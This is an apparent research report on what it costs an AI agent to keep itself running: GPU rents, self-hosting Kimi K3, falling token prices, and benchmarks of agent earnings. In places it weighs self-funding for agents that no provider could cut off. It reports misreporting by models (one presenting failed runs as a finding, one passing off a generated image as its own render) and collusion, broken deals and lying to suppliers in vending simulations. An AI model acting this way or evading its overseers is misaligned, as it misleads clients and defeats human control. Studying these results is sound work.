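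The shortage may be easing. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported in late November that SpaceX had cut the rent for its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes AI start-ups that seem to have rented too much. However, 中财网 reported on 4 December that rents were broadly stable after a small one-off drop in the on-demand market. It also estimated that a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months, which leaves plenty of room for prices to fall.

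### Why the price indexes disagree

In mid-October, one index put the rental price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour and another put it at $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains that the lower figure came from completed rentals at neoclouds and gave more weight to large ones. The higher figure was the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers. Large customers negotiate discounts, so an individual renter will probably pay closer to the advertised price.

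Advertised prices can also hide a shortage. Providers tend to change their on-demand prices only occasionally, so when demand rises, the machines sell out before the price moves. For example, SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100, which combines many kinds of price, stayed at about $2.80 from January to March 2026 while one-year contracts became a third more expensive.

The gap even changes direction between chips, as Sarı's medians and the late-November prices from EconoTimes show.

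| Chip | Advertised on-demand median, early November | Index price, 28 November |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.92 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.61 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $7.99 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $9.32 | $10.85 |

The H100's price was lower in the index than in advertisements, but the three newer chips' prices were higher in the index. Three weeks of price changes explain part of these differences. Advertisements that were slow to change, for machines that had already sold out, probably explain more.

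Better figures may come from the financial data company S&P Global. On 1 December, it began publishing daily on-demand and interruptible prices for the same four chips (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). It gives each price per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

### The monthly cost of a Kimi K3 server

K3 needs at least eight accelerators with 288 GB each, and Moonshot recommends 64. A month has about 730 hours, so at the late-November price eight B300s cost:

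8 × $10.85 = $86.80 an hour

$86.80 × 730 = $63,364 a month

The same calculation with Sarı's medians gives lower figures.

| Price used | Per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs, per hour | Eight GPUs, per month | 64 GPUs, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised, reserved | $5.02 | $40 | $29,000 | $235,000 |
| Advertised, on demand | $9.32 | $75 | $54,000 | $435,000 |
| Index, 28 November | $10.85 | $87 | $63,000 | $507,000 |

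Someone who rents at short notice can expect to pay $54,000 to $63,000 a month for the smallest server that runs K3 as released, possibly plus storage and network charges. A company with steady revenue can afford this, but it is a lot for an AI agent that has to earn the money itself.

An agent can rent a server by the hour instead of by the month. An hour costs less than $90, so the agent could do this for a single difficult task if a server is available.

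### From rent to cost per token

To compare renting with buying tokens, divide the rent by the number of tokens that the server writes:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use)

A server rented at $86.80 an hour must generate 5.8 million tokens an hour, or about 1,600 per second around the clock, to match Moonshot's price of $15 per million tokens. If it is busy only half the time, each token costs twice as much. The break-even speed falls to about 1,380 tokens per second at the on-demand median of $9.32 per GPU-hour, and to about 740 at the reserved price.

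A single user gets nowhere near that. One user on Nvidia's GB300 accelerators got 118 tokens per second from K3. If the rented server matched that speed and ran without pause, a million tokens would cost $204, almost 14 times Moonshot's price. With a draft model, the user got 370 tokens per second, which would lower the cost to $65.

Older chips don't solve the problem. The test of K3 on sixteen H200s produced 16.8 tokens per second for one request, or about $1,200 per million tokens at Sarı's median rent. Running 54 requests at once still cost $139 per million. QuantTrio's compressed version produced 800 to 900 tokens per second for 64 users on eight H200s. At rents of $4.61 to $6.88 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $12 to $18 per million tokens, which is close to Moonshot's price, but the compressed model may be less capable.

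These figures leave out the text the model reads, which adds to a host's bill but also takes up part of a self-hosted server's time. If an agent reads four tokens for each one it writes, and input costs $3 per million, buying tokens would cost $27 for every million written. The break-even speed would then fall to about 890 tokens written per second, with the server also reading about 3,600 per second. Many hosts charge less for text they have already processed, which would raise the break-even speed.

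### How many servers a given workload needs

Casoria and colleagues built a model of these costs for companies that are deciding whether to use AI. They call each loaded copy of a model a replica, and they calculate the number of GPUs as:

GPUs = ⌈model size ÷ memory per GPU⌉ × ⌈tokens needed ÷ tokens one replica can process⌉

The brackets mean that each result is rounded up. The first part is the number of GPUs one replica needs, and the second is the number of replicas. Using K3's actual file size, the first part is 1,560 ÷ 288 = 5.4, which rounds up to six, although in practice the software needs eight. The second part is at least one, however small the workload. When the workload slightly exceeds what one replica can handle, the renter must rent a second, so costs rise in large steps.

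To estimate a replica's speed, Casoria and colleagues start from 3,000 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100. They assume that speed falls in proportion to the number of active parameters and rises in proportion to the number of GPUs:

3,000 × (8 ÷ 104) × 8 = 1,846 tokens per second for K3

This figure counts both tokens read and tokens written, so if the server reads four tokens for each one it writes, it would write only about 370 per second. A B300 has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, which might raise the rate to about 880. By this rough estimate, a fully loaded B300 server would cost about as much as buying the same tokens, if input costs $3 per million.

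The formula from Casoria and colleagues would give a cost far too low for a lone user. They describe their estimate as an upper limit because it ignores batching, but a speed of 3,000 tokens per second already assumes many simultaneous requests, because an H100 can read the weights of a 16-bit model with 8 billion parameters only about 200 times per second.

### Why hosts can fill a server

Casoria and colleagues apply their model to a company's security team that receives 1,000 alerts a day, about 208 of which need an analyst. Given their assumptions about request length, the team uses 20.6 million tokens a day. A self-hosted model with 180 billion parameters needs five H100s, which cost $960 a day at $8 an hour each. Buying the same number of tokens costs $111 a day at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Even at Sarı's median rent of $3.92 an hour, the GPUs would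 cost $470 a day.

The five GPUs in this example would be in use for only about 36% of the day, so most of the team's rent would pay for idle time, even though its workload is much larger than one person's. Casoria and colleagues conclude that buying tokens is the better choice for most such teams unless privacy rules forbid it.

A commercial host avoids much of that waste by combining requests from thousands of customers who are active at different hours. It can also sign long contracts at lower rents and run K3 on the 64 or more linked chips that Moonshot recommends. If it paid the full $507,000 a month for 64 B300s, it would need to generate about 12,900 tokens per second to cover the rent at Moonshot's price. That is far more than any single customer could use, but a popular host can find that much demand.

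A group of agents can reach the break-even speed more easily than a lone user. If 32 agents each write 50 tokens per second without a break, together they write 1,600, which is enough. One server may not be able to keep up, though. Based only on how fast eight B300s can read the weights, the limit is about 2,750 tokens per second with 32 simultaneous requests and 3,700 with 64, but real systems often fall well short of such limits.

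A few dozen busy agents could perhaps run K3 on their own server for about what Moonshot would charge. Their main reason to self-host would be that no token seller could cut them off. They would also need enough work to keep the server busy day and night.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that hardware rents rose during 2026, while a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic helped push token prices down. A renter therefore has to keep a server busier than before to match a host's price.

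### A model that fits on one card

Renting hardware costs much less for a model with 30 billion parameters, which fits on one RTX 5090 at four bits. Sarı's median rent for that card is $0.72 an hour, or $526 a month, about a hundredth of the cost of a K3 server. Cards with 96 GB, which can hold a model of about 120 billion parameters, typically cost $1.38 to $1.46 an hour on the marketplaces, or a little over $1,000 a month.

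A single user still pays more per token than a host would charge. The RTX 5090 can generate at most about 105 tokens per second with this model, so a million tokens cost at least $1.90. Casoria and colleagues use $0.60 as the output price of an inexpensive hosted model. To match that price, the card would have to generate about 330 tokens per second, which requires processing several requests at once.

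In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) measured how much time is saved when more questions share the hardware at once. They ran 2,993 medical questions through a 32-billion-parameter model on two A800s, which are older Nvidia accelerators. The job took 1,387 seconds with eight questions at a time and 378 seconds with 128 at a time, but each answer slowed from 31 tokens per second to 7.

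Vast.ai offered A800s for about $0.47 an hour in November. At that price, a million output tokens would have cost $1.05 with eight simultaneous questions and $0.28 with 128. The lower figure is within the range of $0.12 to $0.35 that Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives for open-weight models on fully used rented hardware.

For a small model, though, the total cost matters more than the cost per token. Renting a gaming card costs only about $17 a day, even if an agent leaves most of its capacity unused, and the rent would take more than nine months to reach the $5,000 price of a new card.

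## The falling price of a fixed level of ability

The gaming card that rents for $17 a day costs the same whichever model it runs, and every year a better model fits on it. For people who buy tokens, similar progress lowers the price of a given level of ability. To measure this price decline, researchers pick a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it, and repeat the search at later dates.

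That price can fall while the best model becomes more expensive, as in this made-up example.

| Model | Available from | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 50% | $10 |
| B | December | 75% | $20 |
| C | December | 52% | $1 |

Over the year, the price of the best model doubled, but the price of a 50% score fell tenfold because anyone who needs only that score can switch from model A to model C.

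### How fast the price has fallen

In March 2025, Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks. On one of them, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens (a blend of input and output prices). A year later Claude 3 Haiku matched that score for $0.50, and in December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 beat it for $0.12. The price therefore fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch fitted a trend line through all the record-low prices, not just the first and last, and got 40-fold a year.

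Epoch estimates that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score level. The steepest fall in its price table is for GPT-4o's score on the same science questions. The table has only four models for that level, released over seven months, during which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. The 900-fold figure extends the trend line to a full year. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

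Coding tasks give a figure inside this range. WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, and each model gets five attempts at a working program, with feedback between attempts. Reaching GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 per task in June 2023 and about $0.0014 two years later, using Llama 3.3 70B. Across all score levels, the cost halved roughly every two months, a 64-fold drop per year. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give halving times of 1.67 to 2.37 months, or drops of 146-fold to 33-fold per year.

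Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a much slower fall. They took archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gives the cost of the whole test. Then they fitted this equation:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The score scale is stretched near 100%, because the last few points are the hardest to gain. The number c gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

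| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Programming is the closest of the three to an agent's work, but it has the weakest evidence. The main estimate uses 13 data points, which can't rule out that costs stayed flat or rose.

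Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the cost of equal quality fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. That is about sixfold a year, close to what Gundlach and colleagues found. Du also reports much slower falls within price tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, which is less than twofold a year, and flagship models had no clear trend. These figures miss the biggest savings because Du sorted models into tiers by price, with everything above $5 per million input tokens counted as a flagship. When a $0.10 model matches an old $30 one, the two are in different tiers, so the saving is not counted.

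### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's 2025 study compared prices per token, so it missed changes in how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. If the price per token halves but the model writes twice as many tokens, the user saves nothing. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch acknowledged this omission and said the earlier study was probably unusually vulnerable to distortion from models tuned to particular tests.

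Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch now estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

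The WeirdML figures already count the cost of whole tasks, so token use per task can't explain why they fell so much faster than the costs in *The Price of Progress*. The period covered probably matters more, because WeirdML's cost data begin in 2023, when GPT-4 was expensive and had few rivals, while the data in *The Price of Progress* begin in April 2024, after much of the early fall in prices.

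The rate of decline also depends on the score chosen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The price of a newly reached ability falls quickly at first, then more slowly. The cost of running an agent that already uses a very cheap model is therefore unlikely to fall tenfold every year.

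All of these studies measure prices, which may be well above or below the cost of running a model. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. According to Willison, the company credited part of its efficiency gains to GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model that had rewritten some of OpenAI's software for serving models. But those gains lowered serving costs by 20%, so most of the price cut must have come from other savings or a smaller profit margin.

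Some prices are promotional. Google launched two Gemini 4 models at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and both prices are due to double on 1 December. Meta offered one model at a discount of more than 90% to customers who let it use their data. Willison pays Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each for subscriptions and uses about $1,000 worth of tokens from each. Grey-market resellers, mostly in China, also offer cheap access to commercial models by exploiting free trials or paying with stolen cards. An agent could also use these discounts while they last.

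### Hardware, algorithms and competition

To find out what lies behind the fall, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any host can sell access to these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Dividing the fall for open models by the improvement in hardware leaves the part due to algorithms, which here includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The extra fall when closed models are included is a rough measure of competition. Their published figures then break down like this:

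science: 5.3 = 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.15 (competition)

mathematics: 11.7 = 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms) × 2.5 (competition)

The hardware figure is slightly too high. It is based on the cost of a given amount of computing falling by 30% a year, but in the cited source, performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which lowers the cost by only 23%. With that correction, algorithms account for about a 3.5-fold fall in price each year.

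An agent that runs its own model on a rented server doesn't benefit when competition lowers the profit margins of companies that sell tokens, because it doesn't pay those margins. Hardware rents rose in 2026, reversing the hardware part of the trend. That leaves the gains from algorithms, roughly threefold a year, which steep enough rent increases could cancel out.

An earlier version of the analysis found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. That favours agents, which use many more input tokens than output tokens.

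### What the best models cost now

Flagship prices have shown no steady trend. These standard prices per million tokens come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and from OpenAI's price lists of September and November 2026.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
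| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Cached input is text that the provider has already processed.

GPT-5.2, OpenAI's main model of December 2025, launched at $1.75 for input and $14 for output (TestingCatalog, 2025). GPT-6.2 Astra costs 4.6 times as much for input and almost three times as much for output. However, GPT-5.2 also had a Pro version at $21 and $168. ChatGPT uses GPT-6 Astra as the Pro model and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol as the standard one. If those are the right comparisons, the Pro model became much cheaper and the standard model's output price fell from $14 to $10.

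Anthropic's prices have both fallen and risen. Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. According to *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*, Fable 5 launched in June 2026 at $10 and $50, twice the price of the previous flagship, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5.

The most capable open models have also become cheaper. In October, Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro for $2 and $10, a third less than K3, and promised to release the new model's weights in early November. Willison reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 53 and cost five times as much per token.

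### Tokens per task

List prices are a poor guide to the total cost of using a model, because models differ widely in how much text they generate. Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running its tests on each model, and Willison reproduced the figures for October.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of all the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $3,658 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $5,324 |
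| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $8,708 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 | $13,129 |

Opus 5.5's tokens are 60% cheaper than Astra's, but it cost 64% more to run. Small models also save less than their token prices suggest. Qwen3.8 27B, which would fit on a gaming graphics card when quantized to four bits, cost $1,336 to run, more than a third of what K3 cost.

A model can also cost more to use at the same list price if it splits text into more tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 kept its predecessor's list price, apart from an introductory discount, but splits the same text into about 30% more tokens. Willison measured a 42% increase for an English document.

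Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available model on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even though prices per token generally fell. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending, so scores on a fixed budget improved only about half as fast as scores without a spending limit. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and programming.

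This rise may not continue. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra costs less per task than the company's earlier models because it uses far fewer output tokens. OpenAI chose the tests itself, so the saving on other work may be smaller.

### Why long agent tasks cost more

An agent works in steps, and at each step the model takes in the whole record of the task so far. If every step adds m tokens to the record, then over n steps the model rereads:

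m × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 tokens

If each step adds 2,000 tokens of new material and 500 that the model writes, the agent rereads 12.4 million tokens over 100 steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly quadruples the rereading, to 49.8 million tokens.

At Fable 5.2's prices, caching cuts the cost of rereading 12.4 million tokens from $99 to $2.50. Storing the new text in the cache costs another $2.50 and generating output costs $2, so the 100-step task comes to about $7. The 200-step task costs about $19, or 2.7 times as much. Agents can slow this growth by replacing old parts of the record with a summary, but they risk losing details they need later.

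The same pattern appears in a real bill from Willison, who spent about $83 using Fable 5 for software work on the day it came out. The model reread 57.6 million cached tokens and wrote only 300,900, so rereading accounted for $57.60 of the bill. At Fable 5.2's prices, the same tokens would cost about $32. The headline price fell by a fifth in the five months between the two releases, but the cost of this kind of agent work fell by more than 60% because Anthropic cut the price of cached text by 80%.

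Agents also fail more often at long tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work and completes half of all one-hour tasks. It would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and one-sixteenth of four-hour tasks. If each hour's worth of work costs $5 in tokens, a successful one-hour task costs $10 on average, counting failed attempts. A successful four-hour task costs $320, because it takes an average of 16 attempts at $20 each.

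A more capable model changes this calculation far more than cheaper tokens do. An agent that completes half of 12-hour tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 does in METR's tests, would complete 79% of four-hour ones. At the same $5 an hour, each success would cost about $25. These figures are rough because real agents don't fail at a constant rate and can sometimes resume from a saved point.

### Are agents getting more expensive per hour of work?

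In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to examine whether agents handle longer tasks only because people spend more on them. Ord divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the time a skilled person would need to do it, which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage.

The hourly cost rises steeply as tasks approach the longest a model can handle. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of around 45 minutes (about $10 per task) and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks ($240 per task). OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of 1.5-hour tasks, more than the human expert. These rates are for tasks that the agent fails half the time, so each success costs about twice as much. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs rise exponentially at the frontier.

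Epoch replied that Ord considered only models that were the best available when they came out, and so missed how quickly the same ability later gets cheaper. If a task costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch added that the fall in cost might slow, because very small models may never become good general agents and heavily distilled ones seem more brittle.

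Other evidence contradicts Ord's conclusion more directly. Relative to the cost of human labour, successive frontier models haven't become more expensive on the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. Among the tasks they complete, longer ones don't cost more per hour of human work. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task AI could handle doubled about every three months. A longer task takes more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours, so a higher cost doesn't by itself mean AI is becoming less competitive with human labour.

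Both sides can be partly right. Ord's figures show that pushing one model to the edge of its ability is expensive, but a newer model may do the same task easily and for much less. An agent short of money would do best to choose tasks well within its model's ability.

### What falling prices mean for an agent

A 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in price greatly helps an agent that only needs to keep running. If the agent buys tokens, and the trend holds for agent work as it has for test questions, the budget that pays for one copy today could pay for five to ten copies of equal ability next year.

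Falling token prices help an agent much less with earning money, because everyone else can buy the same tokens. Suppose an agent charges $100 for a job that costs it $50 to do. A year later the job costs between $5 and $10, but the customer can run the same model for the same price and has little reason to pay $100. The agent's profit on each job could easily shrink. Fraud and theft are different because a victim's losses don't fall with the price of tokens. However, the victim's bank can also buy better fraud detection for less.

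## What AI agents have earned

Even with cheaper tokens, an agent can keep running only if it has income to pay for them. Researchers and companies have published many dollar figures for what agents can earn, but most of that money was never paid. In some tests, an agent redoes a job that a client already paid a person to do, and researchers count it as done if the work is good enough. In others, the agent runs a simulated business. Few experiments have involved real customers or markets, and in those, people nearly always supplied the starting money, accounts or customers.

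### Freelance projects with a known price

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the broadest tests of paid work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed on Upwork, an online marketplace, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, according to *AI打工大排行* by the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026). Dividing the average value by the average time gives about $21 an hour.

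The agent receives the client's brief and files. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

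The best agent at launch, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects. The record has since risen more than sixteenfold.

| Reported | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
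| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the November figures from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2, so the company that made the winning model also published its score. Epoch AI says on its *Remote Labor Index* page that there isn't enough information to judge the benchmark's quality. Still, an increase this large is unlikely to come from grading alone.

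Part of the rise comes from giving the agents a better setup. In July, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, an A100 accelerator. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. According to the Center for AI Safety, this improved results and made it worth spending more on each project.

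The automation rate doesn't subtract the cost of running the models. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, and the other two models had up to $50. If every attempt had used its full budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8, counting failed attempts. Real costs were lower, because the organisers set the budgets so that most projects wouldn't reach them. With the same $150 limit, Fable 5.2's success rate would lower the cost to at most about $360 per accepted project. The average project paid $600, but the accepted ones may have paid less.

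An agent working alone would have trouble telling its good work from its bad. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a frontier model and calibrated it on older agents. The judge rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering its own crude 3D model, which could only be spotted by opening the 3D file. A freelancer who delivered work like this would soon have to pay refunds and would get poor ratings.

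An agent also can't find easier jobs just by choosing ones that take people less time. METR's results would suggest that approach, but the success rate on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as the time a person needed increased. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

The index also leaves out much of what a freelancer does to get paid, since somebody had already found the client, agreed a price and collected the files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. Qu and colleagues cite the index as showing that agents completed freelance projects on Upwork, but no client hired or paid an agent.

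Closed models hold all the recent records. Open models lag by four months on average, but by more in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* puts the lag at six to seven months. Counting back from November, a four-month lag would put the best open model near July's record of 16%, while a seven-month lag would put it nearer the 4% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored earlier in the year. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high score on the Intelligence Index suggests that the lower estimate is too pessimistic, but that index doesn't test whether a model can design a ring or edit a video.

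### Programming jobs

OpenAI had tried a similar approach with software in February 2025. Its SWE-Lancer benchmark contains 1,488 jobs from Upwork, for which the software company Expensify had paid $1 million in total. In about half of the jobs, the model must fix a bug or build a feature, and automated tests then check the program by using it as a customer would. In the rest, the model acts as a manager and picks the best of several freelancers' proposals.

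Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing jobs worth about $403,000. That figure is easy to misread because management tasks account for $585,000 of the benchmark's $1 million total, and the model completes each one by choosing from a short list. No company would pay an unknown outsider thousands of dollars to make that choice. On the public part of the benchmark, Claude solved only 26% of the coding jobs.

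Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 80% of SWE-Lancer's coding jobs. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how quickly agents learned to do small, well-specified programming work. The newsletter Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra a fully capable AI engineer after using more than 20 billion tokens of it. Programming is probably the lawful work where an agent could most easily deliver something worth paying for. However, SWE-Lancer's dollar totals don't include the cost of running the models, and Expensify could now run the same models itself.

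### Work that an employer would accept

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. A customer wouldn't pay 65% of the price for such work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A client would refuse to pay for this work, or would buy a false result if they missed the error.

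Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index.

Fable 5.2 can match professionals on 41% of freelance projects but fails to replace anyone at Epoch, partly because Epoch's tasks depend more on context and judgement. The way Epoch chooses tasks is another reason. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models master them makes models look weaker. An agent doesn't need to replace an employee to earn income, and making simple charts might be enough if somebody would still pay for them.

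### Simulated vending machines

Vending-Bench, from the safety-testing company Andon Labs, tests other skills needed to earn a living, such as finding work, setting prices and managing money. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It researches products, negotiates with suppliers by email, sets prices and decides when to restock. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

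*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a test in which an AI agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The agent also pays $100 for every million tokens it writes, two and a half times what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. Few other tests measure both revenue and running costs, a research gap that Qu and colleagues identify.

In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, or a profit of about $29 a day after subtracting the starting money. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the standard version of the simulation, which doesn't pit agents against each other, so the agents probably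 still have a lot of room to improve.

Opus 5 earned some of its money dishonestly. It went further than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then undercut them. Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Distill Intelligence reports that in an earlier test, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs and still earned less than expected. Real suppliers can stop doing business with an agent that lies to them, and price-fixing is illegal in most countries, so agents might not earn some of this profit outside the simulation.

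K3, the only open-weight model of the three, finished behind Opus 5. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open model from Moonshot, beat the human baseline in the first version of Vending-Bench, according to Aigazine. Andon Labs first tested it through another company's servers, then repeated the test through Moonshot's own, where it became the best open model. Anyone running the same open weights may get worse results than the developer if the serving software has faults or the settings are wrong.

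### Real shops with AI managers

Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. People did the physical work.

In its first month, in spring 2025, the shop Claude ran fell in net worth from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude didn't accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal that had become an office joke, for less than it had paid. It also gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

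The shop had far fewer loss-making weeks in its second phase. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and additional agents at the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped most. The agent could still be fooled. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, and the machine lost hundreds of dollars.

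These shops had help that an agent operating outside human control would lack. By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025), so the customers worked nearby and knew about the experiment. Some of them tested the agent for fun, which cost it money, but they also gave it a market without advertising. Andon Labs charged the agents for restocking, which made their finances more realistic, but Anthropic's report on the first phase doesn't include a charge for Claude's tokens.

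In later, more ambitious experiments, Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a physical shop and another, Mona, in charge of a business in Sweden. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, a little under $5,000, and accepted a loss on one event for the publicity. The sales figure doesn't subtract goods, rent and staff, so it doesn't show whether Mona could cover its own costs.

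Project Vend is more useful evidence than most success stories because Andon Labs and Anthropic were open about its losses. They were studying how agents fail, so they had a reason to publish the embarrassing parts. But both phases used closed models, and an agent that hosted its own model would probably have made more mistakes at the time.

### Blog posts, trading and donations

The best-known case of an agent earning money online is much simpler. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Benavides about an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week from the platform that hosted them, or about ten cents a post.

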